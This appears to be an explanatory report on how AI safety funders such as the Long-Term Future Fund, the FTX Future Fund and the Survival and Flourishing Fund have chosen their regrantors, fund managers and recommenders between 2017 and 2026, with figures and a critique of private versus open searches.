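# How AI safety regrantors, fund managers and recommenders are chosen

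## What regrantors, fund managers and recommenders decide

AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the risks of advanced AI systems, gets much of its money from philanthropy. Donors fund research groups, policy organisations, training programmes and individual researchers. Some of this money goes through foundations with professional staff, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and some goes through people who decide on grants alongside another job, for example at a research institute or a newsletter.

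A *fund manager* sits on a committee that scores applications to a pooled fund. A *regrantor* recommends grants from a budget of someone else's money, without a committee vote. A *recommender* evaluates the applications in one round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the funder (the person or organization whose money it is) decides how much weight to give the advice.

Regrantors, fund managers and recommenders are not programme officers, whom foundations hire like other staff and pay to make grants. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*, the 2022 post that opened one of the largest part-time schemes, told prospective regrantors that they would not be employees of the FTX Future Fund or entitled to speak for it. Grant sizes can also differ greatly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the research nonprofit Redwood Research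 runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving. The average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a committee of mostly part-time managers, was $34,600 in the year to March 2023, about a thousandth of that amount.

### The organisations, 2017 to 2026

Several of these bodies came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with doing the most good.

- 2017: the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the committee-run EA Funds, starts work at a time when few others make AI safety grants; it closes in 2026.
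- 2019: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, holds a round late in the year, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement* records.
- 2022: the FTX Future Fund, which gives away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invites a first cohort of 21 regrantors in February; the exchange collapses in November.
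- 2023: Manifund, a grants website from the makers of the prediction market Manifold, gives budgets to 14 regrantors.
- 2023: Lightspeed Grants opens, with evaluators who estimate the value of each project at several levels of funding.
- 2026: the Transformative AI Fund, also part of EA Funds, takes up much of the Long-Term Future Fund's territory under a new team.
- 2026: Lightcone Commons opens a platform where evaluators rank projects and funders choose which evaluators to follow; by November it has decided its first grants.

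### Why a funder hands decisions to outsiders

A foundation's staff can fund only what they hear about. Grantmakers use the investors' term *dealflow* for the possible grants a person hears about through work and contacts, and the basic case for delegation is that a hundred people with different jobs have more dealflow than a small office. The FTX Future Fund reasoned that large funders do not always know of the best opportunities, so it wanted people with good ideas for grants that its own staff were likely to miss. It tended to favour people who did not already have easy access to money.

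For example, one of the fund's regrantors came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, while Leach had yet to answer an offer from a law firm. An office in another city seems unlikely to have found the paper and acted before the firm's deadline.

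*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), a review by the fund's staff four months after the launch, gives figures for the whole regranting programme. By mid-June 2022, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31m, of which 110 were for less than $50,000. The staff's own 25 grants came to about $73m. Each dollar granted through regrantors took less than half as much staff time as a dollar granted through the fund's open call for applications.

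Beckstead and colleagues thought that they would not have known about a majority of the regrants by default, and that about 80% of the money had gone to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. These are a team's early opinions of its own programme, but if they are roughly right, the regrantors were useful more for finding grants than for judging them differently. A funder who wants that benefit should choose regrantors based on who they know. Knowing people was evidently not enough, though, since more than half of the regrantors had made no grants when the team gave these opinions.

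A second argument concerns judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted grantees to do, such as technical research or running organisations. According to the statement announcing its closure, full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop "deep" views of the field, which implies that a grantmaker's main job helps qualify them to assess grants. Manifund also cites speed, because one person can agree to a grant without convening a committee.

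The main job also competes for the same hours. According to that closing statement, small grants in particular benefit from dedicated staff, and the managers stopped partly because their other opportunities felt more valuable to them. The workload had grown a good deal by then. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, reports 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. A person picked for deep involvement in a field will also tend to know the applicants personally, which is why the FTX Future Fund screened regrants for conflicts of interest.

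The argument resumed in late November 2026, when Young (2026) wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that it felt like a return to a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022" and asked how Lightcone Commons could make it go better this time.

### One application by three routes

Suppose a researcher with a new doctorate in machine learning asks for $50,000 to spend eight months studying how deception might show up inside a language model. Four people can judge the request. One is enthusiastic, one is fairly keen, and two are lukewarm.

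In the first case, the four sit on a committee that works as the Long-Term Future Fund did in 2023. One manager took charge of each application, assessed it and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.9 that year, after earlier values between 2.0 and 2.5. If the four give +5, +3, +2 and +1, the average is 2.75, so the researcher would get nothing in 2023 but would have been funded a year earlier. If the manager who gave +1 were replaced by one who gave +2, the average would rise to 3.0 and the fund would approve the grant.

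So a single committee member has little effect on a decision unless it is close. A member can block a grant more easily than secure one, because the threshold is so near the top of the scale. If three managers give the highest possible mark and a fourth gives the lowest, the average is 2.5 and the application fails. The manager in charge of an application probably has more influence than the others. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which uses the same scoring system, the other managers read that person's assessment before they score, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*.

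If the enthusiast had a regrantor's budget instead, the other three opinions wouldn't count, and the choice of regrantor would almost decide the grant. Manifund's budgets in 2023 ran from $50,000 to $400,000, so this grant would use up the smallest budget or an eighth of the largest. The regrantor talks to the researcher and writes up the reasons for the grant, and Manifund's staff check that it is legitimate, legal and in line with their mission. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. If it had given the budget to one of the lukewarm pair, the money would have gone elsewhere, and the researcher's best hope would have been that another regrantor browsing the site would fund the work.

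Whether that is a fault depends on how far you trust a single enthusiastic person's judgment. A commenter on Manifund's launch who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund preferred averaging people's votes and thought he did his best grantmaking in a team. Manifund's side answered that teamwork also has drawbacks. It would rather move fast on grants below perhaps $20,000, but could see the sense of a vote above some larger sum, perhaps $100,000. Our $50,000 falls between those figures, and neither side offered much argument about grants of that size.

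The Survival and Flourishing Fund has more steps. It cannot recommend money for an individual researcher without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant on the researcher's behalf. To be guaranteed a place in the round, the application then needs a small early grant from a Speculator, a person with a budget for fast grants between rounds, though a recommender can add an application by hand without one. The recommenders then estimate how much good each further sum would do, and a formula, the S-Process, turns the estimates into grant amounts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the formula gives each recommender a turn at distributing money to whatever that person values most.

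One enthusiastic recommender can therefore be enough, as the designers intended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a process that favours projects at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects every recommender is excited to fund. The results are consistent with this, as far as outsiders can check. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a $53,000 recommendation for the start-up programme Seldon Labs, about the amount our researcher wants. All of it came from one of the round's three panels, which had six recommenders.

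A recommender's enthusiasm gets a project funded only if she has enough money to direct. Suppose the enthusiast values $1.5m worth of other projects above this one. The researcher gets the $50,000 if the funder lets her direct $2m, but if she can direct only $1m, he gets nothing from her unless other recommenders have already funded enough of the projects ahead of his. The amounts recommenders direct can vary widely. The 2025 round had two specialised panels of three recommenders each, one on freedom and one on fairness, and the fund expected each panel to direct between $2m and $4m. The freedom panel directed $13.99m and the fairness panel $1.8m. The gap reflects both Tallinn's trust in the recommenders and their own estimates of how much money was worth spending, and the totals do not show how much each contributed.

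### Four choices behind every roster

For every route into these roles, someone has to decide who can be considered, who chooses among them, how much money or influence each person gets, and what determines whether a person stays in the role. The schemes differ on all four, and an organisation can be open about one while disclosing nothing about another.

These programs are most open when gathering candidates. The FTX Future Fund drew on its existing networks but also let people nominate themselves or others through forms. Manifund took applications from would-be regrantors. For its 2026 rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked the public to email names of possible recommenders and listed the expertise it wanted, including brain-computer interfaces and monopoly law. Open calls like these widen the pool, but whoever chooses from it has as much discretion as before.

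A few people usually choose who fills these roles. The Survival and Flourishing Fund draws up its list of candidates with the round's funders and then sends invitations, while Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators. The founder of Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka, recruits evaluators, and any funder can bring in more. Manifund donors can choose which regrantors receive their donations.

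Funders also decide how large a share each person gets, and the timing of that decision matters a great deal. A regrantor gets the budget before finding the grants, so the funder has to judge the person. The FTX Future Fund gave regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and relied mainly on a screen for harmful grants as protection. A funder at Lightcone Commons can read almost all the evaluations before committing any money, then follow one evaluator closely and ignore another, so inviting the wrong person does much less harm. A committee that averages its scores gives each one the same weight, which leaves little to adjust, so the result depends almost entirely on who is appointed.

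Renewal is the hardest of the four to observe. Beckstead and colleagues topped up the budgets of some very active regrantors who had spent everything and made good grants. At the Long-Term Future Fund, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan joined as permanent managers and left during the former chair's time on the fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders change each round, but some return. Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman appear in both its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the 2025 list, and Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, put his total at four rounds. Six of the twelve recommenders in 2024 and three of the twelve in 2025 kept their names private, so others may have returned too.

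## How EA Funds appointed managers of the Long-Term Future Fund

Nick Beckstead initially ran the Long-Term Future Fund alone. In autumn 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed EA Funds, replaced him with a committee of five and kept him on as an adviser. CEA expected a committee to spend more time on each grant, bring a wider range of views and personal contacts, and give more people practice at grantmaking.

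### Chairs who picked their own teams

The new chair, Matt Fallshaw, chose the other four members in consultation with Marek Duda of CEA. They were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Fallshaw said he had picked them for qualities including intelligence, knowledge, and connections to likely grantees and possible advisers. Fallshaw himself spent nearly half his time on projects for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley whose board he had recently left.

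One commenter could not find an expert researcher on the list and asked what qualified the team to evaluate research grants. Fallshaw replied that the team would consult outside experts when it lacked the knowledge. The commenter countered that only people with a record in a field can judge research proposals in it, and that any funder of vaccine research would take this for granted. The commenter seems to have wanted a team that worked like a journal's editors, who find expert referees for each paper, while Fallshaw had put together generalists who would judge most applications themselves. In 2021 EA Funds still tentatively preferred generalists to specialists in particular risks other than AI, because it received few applications on any one of those risks.

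Lewis Bollard, who chaired the Animal Welfare Fund, another of the EA Funds, let Animal Charity Evaluators name two of its own staff to his committee. Critics of the group's research objected, and Bollard came to think he should have picked the two people himself, because donors might assume the fund's grants reflected the group's views. Both left the committee the following year, when the group set up its own fund.

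The next changes followed much the same pattern. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*, the fund chairs and CEA agreed on new appointments after consulting committee members and outside advisers. Fallshaw stepped down from the Long-Term Future Fund and Wage took over as chair. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* lists the managers as of December 2020 as Wage, Toner, Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, all volunteers.

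### The search of December 2020 to February 2021

In *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere 2021), Jonas Vollmer, then the executive director of EA Funds, and his colleague Sam Deere described the organisation's appointments in these years as "somewhat ad hoc". Managers had no fixed terms, so nobody had a regular occasion to review their performance. The funds were also short-staffed. They had received a record number of grant applications in November 2020, and several managers expected to leave soon.

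EA Funds therefore ran a single process, described below, for its three committee-run funds: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement itself.

1. EA Funds asked existing managers, trustees and advisers to nominate people, and circulated a job description and application form among the nominees. Nominees could suggest others from their own networks. There was no public advert.
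2. Sixty-six new candidates applied, and some existing managers reapplied.
3. Candidates completed work tests or sent in a suitable piece of existing work, for example from an earlier application to Open Philanthropy. One test was to evaluate a grant. Another was to propose ideas for *active grantmaking*, which means getting new projects started instead of waiting for applications. Would-be chairs also wrote about the fund's strategy.
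4. In most cases two or more reviewers graded each sample without knowing whose it was.
5. EA Funds tried to settle its remaining doubts through interviews, formal and informal references, and internal discussion.
6. A committee of four made the appointments. Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Beckstead were trustees of CEA, and Vollmer was the fourth member. Members stood aside from some decisions because of conflicts of interest.
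7. Those appointed received two-year terms, with the grant round of March and April 2021 as a trial. They could reapply at the end.

The Long-Term Future Fund gained no new permanent manager from this work, at least at first. Bergal became chair, Habryka and Gleave stayed, and Wage and Toner left, so the permanent team shrank from five to three. Across the three funds, at least seven of the twelve permanent places went to people who already held one, so at most five of the 66 new applicants, or about one in thirteen, got a place.

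It is unclear why so few were selected. The newcomers may have done worse than the existing managers, or they may have had too little time, since EA Funds found that more experienced candidates usually had less time to offer. EA Funds also planned to appoint several more managers over the following months and told some candidates it was interested in them for funds that did not yet exist.

Jonas_ and SamDeere described the choices they found difficult. Some candidates did excellently on one work test and below average on the other, and EA Funds gave slightly more weight to the test of evaluating a grant. It was harder to decide what to do when a test and a reference disagreed. A good candidate might do badly on a test because of an off day or because they had never done that kind of task before. But a committee that relies on informal references risks becoming an echo chamber, in which people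 vouch for those who already think as they do. EA Funds took a middle route and was not sure it had judged this correctly.

That middle route only covered candidates who were already in the process, and to enter it, a person needed somebody in the network to nominate them. There is some sign that this affected the pool of candidates. EA Funds struggled to balance the Infrastructure Fund between *longtermists*, who give priority to the very long-run future, and people who focus on present problems such as poverty. It had received many more strong applications from longtermists, so it had to approach more candidates who focused on present problems. The imbalance may simply have reflected who wanted the job, but a search that starts from the contacts of existing managers would produce the same imbalance.

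A reader asked in March 2021 whether the committee's conflict-of-interest policy was public, and asked again the following January, when Vollmer posted a working version. Under that version, a manager should normally stand aside from a grant if the applicant is a partner, close friend, close colleague or housemate. The rules all deal with grants, and there is no separate rule on appointments, where the same ties are at least as likely to arise.

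### Whether the search needed to be private

Vollmer and Deere defended the private search on grounds of trust, networks and effort.

Managers control large sums and see sensitive data, so EA Funds wanted people it could trust, whose judgement and honesty it could check against a track record. It expected this to be much harder with strangers. That is a reasonable worry about appointing strangers, but a weaker reason not to let them apply, because the references, interviews and trial round all came after the application and could have screened them too.

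A former manager who had sat on the board of Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of EA Funds, described some drawbacks of knowing people well in a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Busy managers relied on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants, the former manager wrote, so applicants they already knew had a much better chance. After FTX collapsed, the former manager was sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. The former manager thought part of the problem was that managers were recruited from too narrow a pool, but had not done the hiring and acknowledged that this could be wrong.

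The argument for recruiting through networks is that well-connected managers do substantially better. EA Funds was not expanding into new areas, so it thought it would probably hear of the strongest and best-connected candidates through its own contacts. Some evidence supported this, as applicants recommended directly to EA Funds did substantially better, on average, on the anonymised work tests than those recommended by other candidates or community members. Reviewers mostly did not know whose work they were reading, so personal favour probably doesn't explain the difference. Shared habits of thought might explain some of it, since a reviewer can prefer a familiar style of reasoning without knowing whose it is.

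EA Funds published no figures for this finding, neither the scores nor the sizes of the two groups. A bigger problem is that it compared close contacts with more distant ones, all of whom had come through somebody's network, and tested nobody from an open call. The result suggests that quality falls with distance from the people at the centre, and it may fall further among strangers. But a fund with a handful of seats needs the best people in a group, whatever the group's average, and a large group with a lower average may contain more of them.

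How many good candidates a private search misses depends on how much lower open-call applicants score on average, as an invented example shows. Suppose 30 people come by direct recommendation and an open call would bring in another 200. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and EA Funds would be willing to appoint anyone who scores at least one standard deviation above the average of the 30. About five of the 30 pass. If the open-call average is half a standard deviation lower, about 13 of the 200 also pass, so the private search misses most of the good candidates. If it is one and a half standard deviations lower, only about one of the 200 passes, so the private search misses very few. "Substantially better" could describe either gap, and EA Funds had not measured the gap between its contacts and strangers.

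The third argument is that public hiring takes more work from both applicants and the people hiring, who would have to grade those 200 tests. For a role that takes only a few hours a week, this is the strongest of the arguments. Vollmer had to defend it almost immediately, in the case of the managers with the most temporary appointments.

### Guest managers and the 200 hours

EA Funds also appointed *guest managers*, who served for one or more grant rounds, and chose them in a very similar way to permanent managers. It wanted the guests to bring in other viewpoints and learn the work, and hoped to build a pool of people it could later appoint permanently. The guests also created work for a fund's chair, who had to select and train them, and for the other managers, who had to check their recommendations. The Long-Term Future Fund's first guests were Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger.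 EA Funds had planned to name them only in its reports on that round's grants, but added their names to the announcement after a reader asked why they were secret.

Brian Tan, a reader active in the EA community, thought the private search made sense for the permanent posts but asked for public applications for guest managers. He wrote that quite a few people might suit the role but not know anyone who would nominate them. Vollmer replied that if 200 people each spent an hour on a form, applying would take 200 hours in total. EA Funds might appoint five of them, who would each give the fund about 50 hours, or 250 hours in all. He did not think improving how the fund used those 250 hours was worth 200 hours of applicants' time plus staff time.

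Tan suggested a ten-minute expression of interest, after which EA Funds could invite the most promising 10 to 30 people to fill in the longer form. If there were 200 applicants, as Vollmer assumed, they would spend a total of 43 to 63 hours on this, which makes the objection much weaker. Vollmer agreed that it could be a good idea once EA Funds had a faster and more reliable way to screen applications. He also knew some of Tan's work, and thought the existing process would already reach anyone as well connected as Tan. That may well have been true, but it doesn't help people with fewer connections.

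Vollmer's estimate also left out the scheme's longer-term purpose. A guest place was an extended trial for a permanent one, and at least two of the first three guests, Hubinger and Eth, later became regular managers of the fund. The people who found good guests in 2021 were therefore partly choosing the committee of later years, and counting only the 50 hours undervalues that work.

By 2023 the fund had a public form for people interested in becoming managers. One commenter on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* expected self-nomination to work badly, because people who lack a skill tend to overrate themselves at it, and preferred a system of scouts and nominations. The reply was that the form would be light, and that the fund would skim the answers and approach only the people who excited it. This is close to what Tan had proposed two years earlier.

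### Why Bergal found it hard to hire

Bergal chaired the fund from February 2021 and wrote *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* as she prepared to leave in 2023. She had hired a number of new managers, but several soon left to concentrate on their other work, and applications had roughly quadrupled. The fund had trouble finding replacements, especially in technical AI alignment, the research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Suitable people generally wanted to focus on their own research. Bergal was not convinced that people doing good research should take a second job as fund managers, and she admitted that this doubt had made her worse at recruiting them.

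Pay probably made little difference. Managers had been able to earn $40 an hour as contractors since 2021, but that is not much for a machine learning researcher, and some managers still worked unpaid.

A reader was puzzled by the shortage, given that the FTX Future Fund and Manifund seemed to have found part-time grantmakers easily. Bergal answered that regrantors could wait for a grant that excited them and make it when it suited them, while fund managers had to work through whatever applications came in. The fund asked managers for at least five hours a week, though in practice they did less. Gleave had by then left the Long-Term Future Fund and become a regrantor at Manifund.

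Bergal had tried to solve the problem by accepting less experienced people, but this gave her more work when the chair was already the bottleneck. Managers she thought weaker sometimes rejected a grant she considered really good or overlooked a serious drawback in another. She could not tell from a summary whether this had happened, so she felt obliged to read the whole application herself. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, had also become less keen to hire people close to the hiring bar, and more interested in creating junior posts with proper management. The Infrastructure Fund had already tried assistant managers, and he thought this had generally gone well.

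The former manager who complained of a narrow pool wanted instead to appoint people with more time and less expertise, and to give them training and support. Another commenter proposed letting junior grantmakers approve low-risk applications and send only the risky ones to a senior colleague. Bergal had said earlier in the same discussion that some other set-up might well be better overall than hers. She was confident only that lowering the bar would lead to worse grants by her own standards, and did not know how much worse. The evidence on both sides comes from a few people's experience in one fund, but it suggests that the shortage depended on how the fund was set up. When a chair checks everything, each weak appointment takes up the chair's time, so it is rational to appoint very few people.

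This mattered more because the committee no longer evaluated most applications together. By 2023, most applications went to a single manager, with Bergal as a second reader. Bergal said the fund's culture had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". An applicant's chances depended heavily on which manager received the application.

EA Funds also changed its mind about who could be chair. In 2021 it said it would be helpful to appoint people who did not already control another pool of money, for instance as a programme officer at a large foundation. Bergal had just accepted a role at Open Philanthropy, but EA Funds decided that the benefits of appointing her outweighed the drawbacks. By 2023 it wanted to be more clearly independent of Open Philanthropy. *EA Funds organisational update*, published that year, said that the chairs of both the Long-Term Future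 Fund and the Infrastructure Fund would step down, and that EA Funds was unlikely to let future chairs also work at Open Philanthropy.

The team grew again after Bergal's time. An EA Funds staff list, probably from 2024, shows eight regular managers: Habryka, Parikh, Linchuan Zhang, Lawrence Chan, Thomas Larsen, Lauro Langosco, Clara Collier and Eth, with Eli Lifland as a guest. There seems to be no public account comparable to the 2021 one of how the newer members were chosen, so it is unclear whether the fund kept the work tests and two-year terms.

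### Two open searches for a full-time head

Bergal's departure led to the fund's first full public search. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Zhang, 2023) invited anyone to apply and described in unusual detail what the fund wanted. It listed a conscientiousness score below the 30th percentile on a standard personality test as a sign of poor fit. A reader with a grantmaking job replied that he had scored in the third percentile, probably because he had compared himself with very punctual people. Zhang answered that he had trouble with conscientiousness too.

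By 21 November 2023 the fund had assessed a first batch of applications and was still accepting more. It doesn't appear to have appointed anyone. An undated page on Manifund describes Parikh as managing the fund temporarily while it looked for a chair. Notes by Austin and colleagues at Manifund, written in 2024 or later, describe the same arrangement, with about five part-time managers, most of whom volunteered around ten hours a month. Parikh was still in charge in 2026. A couple of years after the advert appeared, a reader asked under it whether the fund had decided against hiring a chair, but got no reply. The fund's reasons are not public.

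The second search came after EA Funds rejoined CEA in the middle of 2025, having run largely on its own for several years. CEA first looked for someone to run all four funds, through an open advert, *CEA is hiring for a Director of EA Funds*. Loïc Watine, who had spent 16 years in the nonprofit sector, took that job in January 2026. Three months later he wrote that each fund needed a full-time leader, citing the Animal Welfare Fund, whose annual fundraising had risen from about $3m to $10m in little more than a year under full-time leadership. That is good evidence that a full-time head can raise money, but it doesn't show whether one picks better grants than a part-time committee.

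CEA then advertised for someone to lead the fund, according to its *Head of the Long-Term Future Fund*. The two searches were for rather different kinds of people.

| | Chair, 2023 | Head of fund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Full time preferred; 20 or more a week considered | Full time |
| Knowledge | Fairly deep understanding of technical AI alignment or another emerging science, for example from three years of research | Strong familiarity with AI safety or other effects of advanced AI, usually broad |
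| Other main criteria | Has led a significant project; respected for good judgement; comfortable raising money | Committed to EA principles; entrepreneurial; good with people |
| Grantmaking experience | Helpful | Helpful |
| Pay | $120,000 to $240,000 | $157,435 in the US including pension, more for an exceptional candidate |
| Tests | Interviews and paid trial tasks for about 30 people | Two test tasks, a short interview, three or four final interviews, a work trial of one or two days, references |
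| After the offer | Three-month trial | No trial period mentioned |
| Result | No known appointment | Lowe Lundin |

In 2023 the fund still wanted a full-time manager with a background like that of its best part-time managers. Such people had been reluctant to give up even five hours a week, so it's not surprising that the search failed. CEA's later list puts less weight on research and more on building an organisation, which should make the post easier to fill.

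Both adverts are also relevant to the 2021 argument that a fund can only vet people it already knows. In 2026 CEA planned to test strangers twice, interview them several times, watch them work for a day or two and check their references. Nobody would ask that much of a volunteer who gives ten hours a month, so an open search may not have been worthwhile for the part-time posts. But the obstacle there was the effort of vetting people, and that effort is worthwhile for a full-time, salaried post.

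Lundin very probably got the job through the advertised hiring process, since his EA Forum profile gives his title as Head of the Long-Term Future Fund at CEA, which matches the advertised post. Neither he nor CEA has said publicly who made the final choice, how many people applied or how he did on the tests. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, writes that he led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, led a group of donors called the Meta Charity Funders and co-founded a training organisation, Impact Academy. He therefore had grantmaking experience, which the advert had treated as a bonus.

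A full-time team at EA Funds runs the new fund, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Lundin reports to Watine, and Parikh advises. Lundin was hiring an associate programme officer to spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. The EA movement's *Opportunities Board* listed the post as open to anyone, with a deadline of 3 September 2026. Lundin cared most about candidates' initiative and knowledge of the field. The public documents don't make clear who besides Lundin decides the fund's grants. He did not say whether he can approve a grant alone, whether the programme officer will have a vote or whether Watine must agree.

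### Why the new team did not inherit the name

EA Funds announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund on 11 August 2026, the same day as Lundin's launch. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh (2026) explained that he and the other managers wanted to step back. He was drawn to other work, and he also mentioned friction with CEA. The grants that excited him most were often legally awkward, such as those to companies or for work close to policy, and he found himself considering a narrower range of grants to suit CEA's operations. He thought this trade-off was reasonable for CEA but didn't want to make it himself.

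The managers could have handed the existing fund to Lundin. Parikh's main reason against this was that its record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement". A completely new team under the old name would start with a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned. If the fund had a new name, donors and applicants would judge Lundin on his own grants. Lundin saw the old fund's identity the same way. Even before filling the post, CEA had planned for a new name, which its advert promised the successful candidate by default.

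The fund's own history only partly fits this argument. In 2018 every decision-maker changed at once, the old manager stayed on as an adviser, and the fund kept its name. Parikh and Lundin's handover looks much the same apart from the name. But the fund was only about a year old in 2018 and had little reputation to pass on, whereas by 2026 it had made more than 820 grants. Later changes to the committee were also gradual, and Habryka stayed on it throughout, but he was the only one of the five 2018 managers still on the staff list of about 2024. A donor who gave in both years was trusting two almost entirely different committees under the same name. If Parikh is right about where the record comes from, donors should always have looked at the list of managers.

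Giving What We Can, which advises donors, has already reacted as he hoped. Its *Effective Altruism Funds* page says that the Transformative AI Fund has a similar remit to its predecessor but a different team, and that Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the new fund.

Parikh applied the same reasoning to the remaining money. About $0.9m, a quarter of the balance, went to start Lundin's fund. The old managers kept control of the other three-quarters, about $2.8m, because donors had relied on their judgement when giving it. Lundin could make recommendations on this part, but the old managers would make the final decisions. They planned to spend much of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, in which Habryka and Parikh were both to take part. Habryka's organisation waived its fees on the money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter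 approved but said the larger risk was that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving the money, because the field was so small.

Some of the managers also planned to continue making grants part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, though Parikh did not name them. A donor who accepts his account of the old fund's record and liked what it did therefore has more reason to follow those managers there than to stay with EA Funds.

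## How the FTX Future Fund picked more than 100 regrantors in 2022

In early 2022, the FTX Future Fund recruited at least 130 outside grantmakers in about five weeks. A year earlier, EA Funds had taken about three months to fill twelve permanent positions. Nick Beckstead was involved in both efforts. The Future Fund could move faster partly because its recruits did not have to work as a committee and its staff would screen every grant.

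### From 21 people to more than 100

On 28 February, leopold and Beckstead (2022) announced the programme in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* and said the fund had already invited 21 people to test it. The team later put the number at 20. ("leopold" is the username of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the fund's team.) They did not explain how they had found these people. The public forms for would-be regrantors opened only with the announcement, so the team presumably already knew or had heard of the people in the first cohort.

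Anyone who applied through the forms had to recommend at least one grant and fill in a short expression of interest. The recommendation resembled the EA Funds work test that asked for ideas for new projects, and it directly tested whether applicants could find what the fund most wanted, a good grant its staff had missed. It was a weaker test of judgement, because applicants send in their best idea and the fund doesn't see how they would assess a bad one.

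The fund does not seem to have discouraged many people from applying. One anonymous donor with cryptocurrency to give away was keen but did not feel ready to direct at least $250,000 a year, then the bottom of the usual range. Aschenbrenner replied that the donor was welcome to apply now.

By early April the programme had more than 100 regrantors. It also had *grant recommenders*, who had no budget but could propose grants through a shorter form and expect some deference from the staff. In their June review, Beckstead and colleagues gave the number of recommenders as more than 50 in one place and more than 60 in another.

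The team that chose the regrantors was very small. Five people signed its November statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), and one of them, Avital Balwit, had only recently joined as of June. In March the team was also working through more than 1,700 applications to its open call for projects. It had advisers, but it can't have spent long on most candidates. The fund didn't publish how many people applied to be regrantors, or how many of those it chose had come through the forms.

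The forms may not have brought in many strangers. In June, Beckstead and colleagues reported dropping the public form for recommending grants, which regrantor applicants had to use. They also dropped an "expression of interest" form, which was probably the same form. Both had been less informative than they hoped. Similarly, most of the open-call applications that interested the staff came from people already in EA or already working on the fund's priorities.

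Two readers thought the publicity was partly to blame. One doubted that three weeks was long enough for an outsider with a full-time job to prepare a proposal. The other, Minh Nguyen, heard of the fund only in mid-April, despite having links to both EA and cryptocurrency. The regrantor programme had also expanded by then.

*Future Fund*, an archive of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, says more bluntly that the fund "deputized friendly experts" because it could not spend its money fast enough. That explanation can't be right for the first cohort, because the fund had already invited them by the day it announced the programme. It is more plausible for the April expansion. "Friendly" is probably fair for at least the regrantors who came from the team's own networks.

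### The kind of person the fund wanted

According to leopold and Beckstead, an excellent regrantor would have expertise in the fund's areas of interest, good judgement about people and projects, diverse networks, the drive to start things, and a willingness to experiment. The fund favoured people without easy access to money and people who might learn a lot from the role. The two expected many of the effective altruists they most admired to get no budget, and said the list would not just be a "who's who" of EA.

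Passing over the people the fund most admired followed from its aim of finding grants the staff would miss. The head of a well-known organisation can usually get a good idea funded already, and the staff have probably heard it. The fund also said it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that EA funders already supported routinely, so a prominent regrantor whose best ideas were all grants to well-known groups would have struggled to spend the budget.

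The criteria conflict, because the best evidence of good judgement about grants is a record of making them, and people without access to money rarely have one. The fund did not say how it weighed the criteria. Its interest in people who would learn from the role suggests it would accept some weaker grants to discover new grantmakers, one of the programme's stated aims. That seems reasonable in an experiment, but it makes the grants a poorer guide to what more experienced regrantors could have done.

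The fund never published a list of its regrantors, so outsiders have only indirect evidence of whether it kept its promise about the "who's who". By mid-June, 41 of the 168 regrants, worth about $7m, had gone to effective altruism itself, more than to any other area except AI. Many of the regrantors were therefore probably close to the movement, though the grants don't show whether they were prominent in it.

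### Budgets, top-ups and pay

At launch, regrantors' budgets typically ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By June the range started at $100,000, so the fund probably added smaller budgets when it expanded. More regrantors had budgets near the bottom of the range than near the top. Unused money would lapse after six months.

The fund had set aside more than $100m for the regrantors and grant recommenders together. If all of it had gone into the budgets of 100 regrantors, the average budget would have been $1m, and a few people would have held most of the money. For example, if 80 of them had $200,000 each, or $16m in all, the other 20 would have needed an average of about $4.2m. That is near the top of what "a few million" usually means, so the fund may well have held some of the $100m back.

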